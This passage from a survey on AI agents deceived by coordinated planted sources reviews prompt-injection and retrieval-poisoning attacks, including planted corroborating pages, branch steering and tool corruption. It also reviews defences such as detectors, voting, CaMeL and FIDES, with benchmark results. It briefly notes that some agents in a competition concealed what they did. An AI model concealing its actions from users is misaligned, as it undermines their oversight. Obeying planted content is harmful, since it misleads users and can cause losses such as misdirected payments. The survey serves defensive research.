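| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 3 well-known claims and 10 narrow ones | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 5 | About one in six supported the claim, and 52% refuted it |
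| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims in data voids | 2 | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

In the GDI figures, most answers that repeated a claim did not endorse it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48%. Those answers made up about 20% of all Claude's answers on these claims and 34% of Mistral's.

One of the questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude reported the claim but noted that every account it had found came from Russian state media quoting a single source, the Russian Defence Ministry. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

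GDI also tried removing the suspected cause by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers that used those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show any effect. This could mean that the blocked sites had little influence, or that Claude found the same claims elsewhere, since the original sources stay available when the blocked sites only republish them.

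Current chatbots do well on better-known subjects. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

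### Invented content that reached chatbots

Journalists and researchers have also put invented content on the live web as a test. In 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to an extract of the BBC article in the Namibian Sun, Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke.

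One page was enough because no one else had written about the subject. Germain's test is therefore good evidence that a planted page can reach a chatbot quickly, but it isn't evidence about agreement.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test that spread its content more widely. Researchers posted about an invented concept on several sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed, so using several sites didn't guarantee success. The invented concept may have done better because it was a data void.

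The most relevant case is an NPR investigation published days before the US midterm elections, which Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises. Without planting any content itself, NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Nineteen of the answers, about half, cited sites made to look like local newspapers. Ten of these sites each promoted one Democratic candidate. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

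Each of the ten candidates was also the only subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. The security firm VisionHeight linked 37 sites in total, but NPR couldn't find out who ran them. A chatbot that looked for a second source on one of these candidates could have found another site from the same group.

This case has more features of coordinated deception than the others, including several linked sources and a disguised origin. But Bot Mutiny doesn't report that the articles made false claims about the candidates. NPR's test recorded what ChatGPT cited but not what it would have answered without the sites. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT used the paired sites to confirm each other.

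### Why there is no confirmed case

To confirm that an agent acted because planted sources agreed, an investigator would need a record of everything the agent read and evidence that one attacker controlled the sources. The investigator would also have to rerun the agent with some of the sources removed, probably many times, because the same model can answer the same question differently. None of the incidents above comes close to meeting this standard.

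The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The companies that run agents hold the logs and have little reason to publish embarrassing ones. Victims may not notice, since agents can conceal what they did, as some did in the public competition. The planted pages may also be gone by the time anyone looks. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to pages with injections in their HTML, about 34% of the injections had disappeared.

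Suppose one in 100 successful attacks led to a detailed public report. After 100 successful attacks, there would still be a 37% chance of no report, and it would take about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. The true reporting rate is unknown. If it's this low, the lack of reports is evidence against there having been many hundreds of successful attacks, but only very weak evidence against a few dozen.

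Coordinated attacks may also be rare so far. Google says that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits, and that in the past AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. Germain needed only one page, and an attacker who can succeed with one page has no reason to write more. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

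If the accounts assistant paid the wrong account, the company would probably find the email first and record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. It might never check whether the assistant had also read a web page and a PDF that gave the same account number.

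## How well do defences that judge the content work?

Defences that judge the content catch many planted instructions but far fewer false claims, and they often do worse on material unlike their training data. Methods that compare sources work when most of the sources the agent reads are honest, but they favour the attacker when most are planted.

### Training models to give outside text less authority

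Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current version, which ranks the system first, then the developer, the user and the tools.

The rule starts with every possible response and goes through the roles in that order. At each role, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If none would remain, it skips those instructions. A tool's output can therefore never override the user's instructions, but the model may still follow an instruction in that output if no higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

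Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret from a user who asks for it. A second model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the model in training and revised it several times. A short program then checked whether the response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

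Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Robustness also improved on attacks and kinds of task that the model hadn't seen in training, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions.

OpenAI's planted-instruction test used a fixed set of attacks, so the company also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task on the trained model (52 compared with 33). A second check of each response reduced the rate to 7.1%. An automated attacker that learned from its results gradually became more successful against the trained model, but the second check slowed its progress.

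The training hardly changed the model's scores on science and mathematics tests, but it lowered the share of chat comparisons that the model won against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

This training can't do much about an attack that fits the user's request. If the user asks the accounts assistant to pay an invoice and an email gives a new account number, the email doesn't conflict with the user's instruction. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences and found that it is fundamentally hard to stop a planted task that matches the task the user set.

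### Detectors of planted instructions

A detector is a separate model, usually small, that reads each tool output before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It is easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors to see whether a good score on one benchmark predicts a good score on another.

Liu ran the correct tool calls for each agent task without a language model, which produced outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed output as injected. The test also included BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless texts and measured how many injections it caught.

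| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench (customer service) | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
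| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA was almost useless for predicting its rank on AgentDojo. The correlation was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings, and even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28. False alarms were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. PIGuard sometimes flagged plainly harmless messages, such as "Password updated", which it gave the highest possible score for an injection.

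Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which accounts for its excellent score there. They also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When these appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the instructions that weren't in its training data. Horizon-Labs' detector was trained on no data from any of the benchmarks, but its training text looked like an agent's input, and it did best on both agent benchmarks. The form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks in it.

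Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request and asked them whether each tool output was meant to make the assistant do something else. The models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks but only 8% to 15% on BIPIA. Giving them the user's request therefore didn't make up for their lack of specialised training.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high for an agent. If a task involves 20 tool outputs and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm. If one output in 1,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches 82% of injections will raise about 12 false alarms for every injection it catches.

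Detectors are especially prone to blocking harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored 0.988 out of 1 on familiar data, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But it blocked 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned subjects such as security or instructions. It usually made these mistakes with high confidence, so no threshold kept both the score above 0.95 and the false alarm rate below 10%.

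The detector blocked more harmless prompts when Shire and Kim changed their format. It blocked 81% of difficult harmless prompts that were wrapped in JSON, surrounded by other text or given an official-looking opening. A smaller detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in programming text. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be hard to classify, so the rates don't apply to a company's ordinary email. But emails about fraud, which an accounts assistant has good reason to read, would be among the harder ones.

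Liu treats these detection rates as upper bounds because they come from fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt their text to a published detector have often defeated it.

### Why these detectors miss false claims

A detector that looks for commands will miss a lie that contains no command, like the false refund promise on the airline-ticket site. In the supplier case, changing one digit of the account number can make a sentence false without altering its grammar, tone or vocabulary. A detector that blocked the false version would have to block almost every honest notice too.

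The same limit applies to any method that judges a claim only by how it reads. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception this way, and Bara's theorem sets a similar limit on recognising copied reports.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tests a checker that looks for planted instructions and signs of misinformation. Each test had 100 samples, 15 of them poisoned. The checker caught all 15 planted instructions, 8 of the passages that contradicted the truth and 3 of the subtler manipulations. It caught none of the passages in which the attacker had swapped one name or similar detail for another. Of these four attacks, the swap is most like changing an account number. The samples are small, but the difference between catching all 15 and catching none is too large to be chance.

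Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss evidence that is true but misleading. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) examines search agents that find true information about a slightly different question and use it to answer the one they were asked. For example, a web page might correctly give the bank details of the supplier's German branch when the invoice comes from its French one. A prompt that told agents to check the exact conditions of the question reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

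### Checking only the doubtful actions

Another approach is to judge each action before the agent takes it. Asking a model to review every action is slow and expensive, so *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, uses ordinary code for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the expected tool calls and where each value in them should come from. A value may come directly from the user, such as an amount of £500, or from a particular field in an earlier result. Sometimes the plan can specify only that the value will be somewhere in an earlier result, such as a free-text email. Code checks each proposed action against the plan and allows it if everything matches. If something differs, or the check is inconclusive, a model reviews the action.

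The review produces a score between 0 and 1:

0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × reliability of the source + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

Necessity is a model's judgement of whether the task requires the action. Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the user's request. SIEVE approves the action if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user if the score is in between.

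Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent must work out what to do from outside content. They compared it with defences including IPIGuard and DRIFT, which hold the agent to a plan or set of rules, and ARGUS, which checks the evidence for each action. All of them used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
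|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

SIEVE's main advantage is how little it interferes with ordinary work. Attacks succeeded about as often against SIEVE as against DRIFT (19 successes out of 320 compared with 21), but the agent completed many more tasks with SIEVE. SIEVE also called the reviewing model 43% less often than a version that reviewed every action.

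SIEVE's results generalised fairly well. It reduced attack success from 21.6% to 4.7% on Kimi K2.6 and from 22.5% to 2.5% on GPT-5.4 mini. However, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed under attack also fell, from 31.9% to 20.6%. On AgentDojo, with an older DeepSeek model, attack success fell from 12.0% to 0.3%. When another model with access to SIEVE's scoring rules rewrote the attacks once, they succeeded 7.5% of the time on AgentLure, though an attacker who could keep revising them might do better.

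All 19 successful attacks in the main test worked because the user had told the agent to follow a task described in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced the whole description. The agent had no authentic version to compare it with. Liang and colleagues point out that asking the user for confirmation may not help, because even the user might not recognise the genuine instruction. They conclude that the agent would need a trusted external reference.

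SIEVE would probably have the same trouble with the supplier's bank details. Its code checks whether the account number came from the expected place, but a false number could come from there too. If the payment went to the reviewing model instead, the model could reasonably judge it necessary, because the user asked for it. A payment has the highest risk rating, so the last term of the score is zero. But if necessity is 1, relevance 0.8 and source reliability only 0.5, the total is 0.83, and SIEVE approves the payment.

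### Outvoting planted passages

When an agent can't tell from a single text whether it's false, it can compare several. The simplest method is a vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, so an attacker can't gain votes by repeating a keyword within a passage. It then discards the rare keywords and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest.

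Xiang and colleagues could prove that, for some questions, this design would give the correct final answer whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. With Mistral-7B, the method answered 71% of one set of short questions correctly without an attack, and this guarantee covered 38%. In tests with actual attacks on two small models, a single planted passage succeeded 37% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% with it.

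RAGSentinel (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious passages before the main model answers. It runs a separate model on the question alone, then on the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes that model's internal numbers. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and treats what remains for each passage as a point. It then finds the geometric median, the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. It keeps passages whose points are close to the median and to one another, up to half of the total, and the main model answers from those.

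When one of ten passages was planted, attacks succeeded 24% to 65% of the time without a defence, 3% to 40% with RobustRAG and 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel. RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two passages, probably because it processes each passage separately. When there was no attack, RAGSentinel lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the questions.

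Both methods assume that genuine passages will outnumber planted ones. Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages about a supplier, and two are planted to give a false account number. If the other eight all give the correct number, that number wins the vote by eight to two. If six are planted, the false number wins by six to four, and a filter that keeps the five passages closest to the consensus could keep only planted ones. Lee and Kim's benchmark has this mixture, with six planted passages out of ten.

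In practice, these methods fail before the attacker has a majority. Quan and colleagues increased the number of planted passages from one to five, using Mistral-7B and three sets of questions.

| Planted passages out of ten | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% to 9% | 63% to 77% |
| 2 | Below 14% | Above 56% |
| 4 or more | Can exceed the share of correct answers | Falls sharply |
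| 5 | Higher than the share of correct answers | 31% on one set |

Four planted passages out of ten are a minority, but some honest passages don't answer the question, so perhaps only three give the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only useful honest passages when they discuss what a defence can achieve. RobustRAG's guarantee covers no questions once five of the ten passages are planted.

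RAGSentinel's proof also becomes weaker as the number of planted passages grows. Its estimate of the honest centre can be wrong by up to

k / (k − 2k′)

times the largest distance between two honest passages, where k is the number of passages and k′ the number planted. For ten passages, this factor is 1.25 with one planted, 5 with four, and infinite with five. The proof also assumes that planted passages lie clearly apart from honest ones in the separate model's representation. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false statement will do so.

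Retrieving more passages can dilute a fixed number of planted ones. When Quan and colleagues increased the total number of passages from 8 to 18 but kept only one planted passage, attack success on HotpotQA fell from 8% to 2%. But an attacker who can write one page can often write several, and a near-duplicate filter removes the extra pages only if their wording is similar enough. A vote would not help the accounts assistant if one person wrote the email, the web page and the PDF, because all three would give the same false number.

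### Automated fact-checking

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should borrow methods from automated fact-checking, which tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. An agent would first decide which claims are worth checking. It would then search for evidence about them, investigate how reliable the sources are, judge whether to believe each claim, and explain its decision to the user.

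This approach addresses false claims directly, and it doesn't need most sources to be honest if the agent can find one good one. It can also reuse earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often return after fact-checkers have addressed them. Schlichtkrull suggests that agents consult databases of published fact-checks. Researchers normally exclude these from their tests because they may not exist when a claim first appears.

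To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote a one-sentence refutation of each of the 60 misleading documents described earlier and a critical report on each document's source. The share of documents that reached the user, averaged over the 19 models, fell as follows.

| Information the model received | Misleading documents passed on |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 89% |
| The document and a fact-check | 39% |
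| The document and a warning about its source | 15% |
| The document, fact-check and warning | 5% |

The warning about the source worked better than a correct fact-check of the claim. Larger models weren't consistently better at using either one. When given the fact-check, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed on 3.3% of the documents, while the version with 405 billion passed on 20%.

These results show that models can use the right answer when someone supplies it, but not that an agent could find the answer itself. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly, and urges caution about letting agents make payments even with this protection.

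A fact-checker that searches the same web as the agent can also find the attacker's other pages and count them as confirmation. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can plant material in the sources that fact-checkers use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, note that researchers had generally developed and tested these systems with search results that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Their benchmark keeps each claim the same and gradually increases the share of poisoned evidence. They found that methods became less reliable under attack in ways that tests with clean evidence didn't reveal.

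Bi and colleagues observed a possible example of this in search agents. When an agent had accepted a planted brand and then found independent evidence about it, it reversed its decision in 81.8% of cases if the planted pages had only asserted the claim, and in 66.7% if they had placed the claim in a natural context or added apparent corroboration. But these percentages come from just 23 runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

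Fact-checking is most useful for claims that independent people have already investigated. No journalist is likely to have checked a small supplier's new account number. Charity appeals are similarly hard to check, because donations peak soon after a disaster, before anyone has had time to publish good evidence. In Schlichtkrull's test, unprotected models relayed almost all of the fraudulent appeals.

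### Weighting tools by their known error rates

A vote counts every source equally, but some sources are more reliable than others. If independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, the best weight for each source's vote is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the source is right. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% source therefore outweighs two 70% sources that disagree with it, but not three.

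In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) compared this kind of weighting with a language model's judgement. The task was to classify records of network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Four detection tools each produced a classification, and Zhang made one, two or three of them report the same wrong answer. This closely resembles coordinated deception because the false reports agree and contain no instructions.

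Each range in the table covers two conditions, one where the same tools were corrupted for a whole batch of records and one where the corrupted tools changed from record to record. An investigator that declined to answer scored zero for that record.

| Method | One tool corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of Llama-3.1-8B | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Judgement of Qwen2.5-7B | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
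| Simple majority | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Votes weighted by known error rates | 98% | 53–55% | 7% |
| Error rates estimated from agreement | 87–100% | 45–84% | 0% |
| Weighted votes plus an independent check | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Fixed rule that tests answers with the check | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the check | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |

With one corrupted tool, known error rates were a much better guide than the models' judgement. When the models failed in this case, they usually declined to answer rather than accept the wrong answer. They sometimes declined even when nobody had interfered. On 300 records where honest tools disagreed, Llama declined to answer 63% of the time, while the weighted vote was at least 99% accurate. When the models accepted a false answer, 95% of their explanations mentioned how many tools agreed on it, a number the attacker controls.

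Known error rates are less useful once an attacker has taken over several tools, because they describe how the tools behaved before the attack. The attacker also gains the influence of any compromised tool with a good record. Estimating the rates from current agreement, using a statistical method called Dawid–Skene, can make things worse because the method gives more weight to tools that tend to agree with the others. When the same two tools were corrupted throughout a batch, it rated both as almost perfectly reliable.

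The methods in the last three rows had evidence that the corrupted tools couldn't alter, from a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples and found the kind it most resembled. Adding the check's result to the weighted vote helped, but three corrupted tools could still outvote it. Testing the tools' proposed answers against it worked better. The fixed rule never accepted a corrupted answer, and the language model did better than the rule only when three tools were corrupted.

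These results overstate how well the check works, because it was right every time when used alone. Zhang therefore added errors to the check's known examples, which lowered its accuracy to between 90% and 59%. The best method then depended on how many tools were corrupted. With none or one, counting the check as an extra vote worked better, because the uncorrupted tools could correct its mistakes. With three, the language model that used the check to test answers was right 52% to 81% of the time, compared with 7% to 27% for the vote.

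Zhang tested models with at most 14 billion parameters on traffic recorded in a laboratory in 2017. Stronger models might judge conflicting tools better. An agent also won't usually know how many of its sources are corrupted, which makes it hard to choose between the two methods. The accounts assistant has to consider that all three notices may be false. If it phones the supplier on a number the company already had, it should use the answer to check the new account number instead of counting it as a fourth vote, because the three notices would outvote it.

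## How well do defences that limit what untrusted content can do work?

Defences that limit what untrusted content can do stop almost all planted instructions in benchmark tests. A strict enough rule also stops a payment to a false account, however many planted sources support it. But these defences block some legitimate work, and they don't prevent false content from corrupting an answer or a choice that the rules allow.

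These defences assume that an attacker may fool the model. Ordinary software outside the model decides which actions the agent may take, based on where information came from, regardless of how convincing it is.

### Information flow control in the supplier case

Information flow control labels data by origin and uses fixed rules, enforced outside the model, to restrict what the labelled data may affect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, dates the idea to work on computer security in the 1970s.

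Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a simple version with two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A value that depends on several others takes the least trusted label among them. If ⊔ means "combined with", then

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, and U ⊔ U = U.

In the supplier case, the steps would be as follows.

1. The user's request to pay the invoice gets the label T. Outsiders could have written the email, the web page and the PDF, so each gets the label U.
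2. A model reads all three and reports that they give the same account number. The report depends on three untrusted items, and U ⊔ U ⊔ U = U.
3. The agent proposes a payment to that account, and the account number brings its label with it.
4. Before the payment tool runs, software checks the proposal against a fixed rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable example, which forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. The payment stops there.

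Ten more agreeing pages could raise a reader's confidence, but they would not change the label or the result. In a more detailed scheme from Costa and colleagues, each label lists everyone who could have written the data. If A, B or C could have written one document and B, C or D another, all four could have influenced a value that depends on both. Combining more sources can lengthen the list but never shorten it, even when the sources agree.

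Rewording untrusted content doesn't remove its label. The software usually can't tell which parts of its input a model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read. More precise tracking is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that models paraphrase and translate what they read, and that outside text can determine an agent's action without any of its words appearing in that action.

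The rule would also block a payment backed by three truthful notices from independent people, because those notices would stay untrusted too.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and it writes a short program that lists the tool calls and how their results fit together. The second model extracts details from untrusted content, such as an address in an email, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the planner's program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and it checks a rule before each tool call.

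For the accounts assistant, the plan might be to open the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and pay. An email can't add a second payment, because the planner never reads it. A false account number could still end up in the first payment, and only the rule on the payment tool would stop it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the first protection control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths in a plan that came from the user's request and other trusted information. They tested it on systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists. They divided AgentDojo's tools among the specialists and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models.

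| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that beat ordinary CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. The coordinator copied text from a tool result into its instructions to a specialist, and the specialist treated the whole message as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL, the newest version, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

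On these fixed attacks, CaMeL made little difference to the two strongest models, which already resisted nearly all of them. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need to recognise an attack to protect against it, so the protection should extend to attacks that aren't in the benchmark. But the software still has to track every influence correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can leave a "trusted" label on a value that an untrusted condition helped to determine. The strict version of CaMeL that Choi and colleagues tested does track this kind of influence, but it completes far fewer tasks.

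More importantly for the supplier, Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all the rules on individual tool calls. Their results therefore show that planted text could not add actions to the plan, but not what would happen to a false account number in an action already in the plan.

### FIDES lets the planner react

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the planner chooses each step after seeing the results of the last one. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has already seen, the software stores it and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass the stored content to another tool without reading it, or use a separate model, which has no tools, to extract something from it. If the planner reads the content itself, everything it decides afterwards becomes untrusted.

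The full rule for consequential actions requires that the decision to call a tool and every value passed to it be trusted. This would stop the payment to the false account. But Costa and colleagues write that the rules in their benchmark tests did not check the values, so an account number in a sealed envelope could apparently have passed, as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the decision to pay.

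Those tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, the benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real. The next table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Type of work | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
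|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four task types, agents completed 84% of tasks without rules and 50% with FIDES, which hides untrusted values. An ordinary agent with the rules imposed on it completed 42%. Better models should narrow the gap between FIDES and agents without rules. On travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised completion with FIDES from 41% to 68%.

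The absence of successful attacks depends partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company has to guess which fields an attacker can reach, and an attacker can use any field it wrongly marks as trusted to get past the rules.

### False content can still corrupt a permitted choice

A plan often contains branches, such as paying an invoice if someone has approved it and otherwise sending a query. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can still determine which branch the agent takes. Researchers call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a new action but can make the agent choose the wrong permitted one.

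FIDES could have the same weakness if its rules allowed short answers to count as safe. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting some of the separate model's answers to yes or no, because a single bit can't carry an attacker's instruction. That's a sensible limit on planted commands, but a false "yes" would still be enough for an attacker who plants three documents saying that the finance manager has approved an invoice.

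Extra checks may not help if they examine the same source. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Whoever controls a page can influence both its screenshot and its underlying code, and some misleading pages passed a check that compared the two.

Answers to the user are also largely unprotected. FIDES normally treats them as harmless and checks only tool calls. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends as planned. In most tests on search and research agents, the harm was a bad recommendation or a slanted report, and the agents produced it by searching, reading and answering, which they were allowed to do.

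Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If an attacker adds material δ that doesn't change the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

CaMeL reportedly gives full protection to an agent's instructions and data flow, but not to its judgement. For example, an agent that reviews scientific papers may give a higher mark to one that praises itself. A competent reviewer can ignore self-praise, but a plausible false fact is harder to handle, because even a competent reader might believe it if they had only the planted documents.

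### Proof of origin is not proof of truth

A better record of where content came from would make labels more accurate. Publishers can create such a record by attaching a digital signature, which shows who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this to the document collections behind government question-answering systems. It rejects documents with missing or forged signatures, ranks official sources above public comments, and compares new documents with established ones.

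Patil tested signature checking on 500 Wikipedia passages and 63 attack documents, with simulated signatures. It stopped every attack by outsiders. Attacks by insiders with valid keys succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% when the insiders adapted to the defence and added false corroborating documents. Both rates were the same as with no defence.

The full system stopped these attacks because it also checked for new documents that covered the same subject as an authoritative one but differed from it. This content check alone stopped every attack in the main test, so the signatures added no measurable protection there, although they are a firmer barrier against outsiders. The full system did worse when an insider edited an existing document, an attack that succeeded 17.5% of the time. It also relies on most of the collection being unpoisoned. When 5% of the collection was already poisoned, the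 attack success rate rose to 5.7%.

A check like this might also flag an honest notice of new bank details, because the notice would cover the same subject as the old record and differ from it. That would be acceptable if the flag led to a phone call, but not if it led to automatic rejection.

A valid signature on the supplier's email would show that someone with the supplier's key signed it, but not that the new account belongs to the supplier, because an intruder may have used the key. Signatures from two different people on the email and the PDF would not make the documents independent, since one person may have copied the account number from the other. Signatures are more useful for revealing dependence, because if the same key signed both documents, the assistant can treat them as one source.

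The Active Provenance Gate traces claims in the other direction, from a finished text back to its evidence. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built it for groups of AI agents that debate a question before another model summarises the debate. Such summaries can invent an agreement that the agents never reached. A checking model calculates

(sentences that the debate record supports) / (all sentences in the summary).

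If the score is still below 0.95 after several attempts at correction, the system publishes a list of disagreements instead of a summary. In simulated crises with severe conflict, correction raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.62, and the gate blocked 75% of the summaries. It blocked 60% in milder conflicts. In a user study of one deadlocked scenario, about three-quarters of the 33 participants thought the gate's report was more faithful to the evidence than an ordinary summary.

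Masłowski and Chudziak state that the gate checks a summary against the record, not the outside world, and they didn't test it on planted sources. If the record contained three planted notices, an accurate summary of them could get a perfect score.

### Giving the agent less power and less to read

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its work requires. An assistant that reads invoices but can't send money can't pay the wrong account. Progent, which Choi and colleagues tested on forged records, enforces such limits. Qu and colleagues point out that its rules constrain an agent's actions but not its reasoning, so false evidence can still lead the agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

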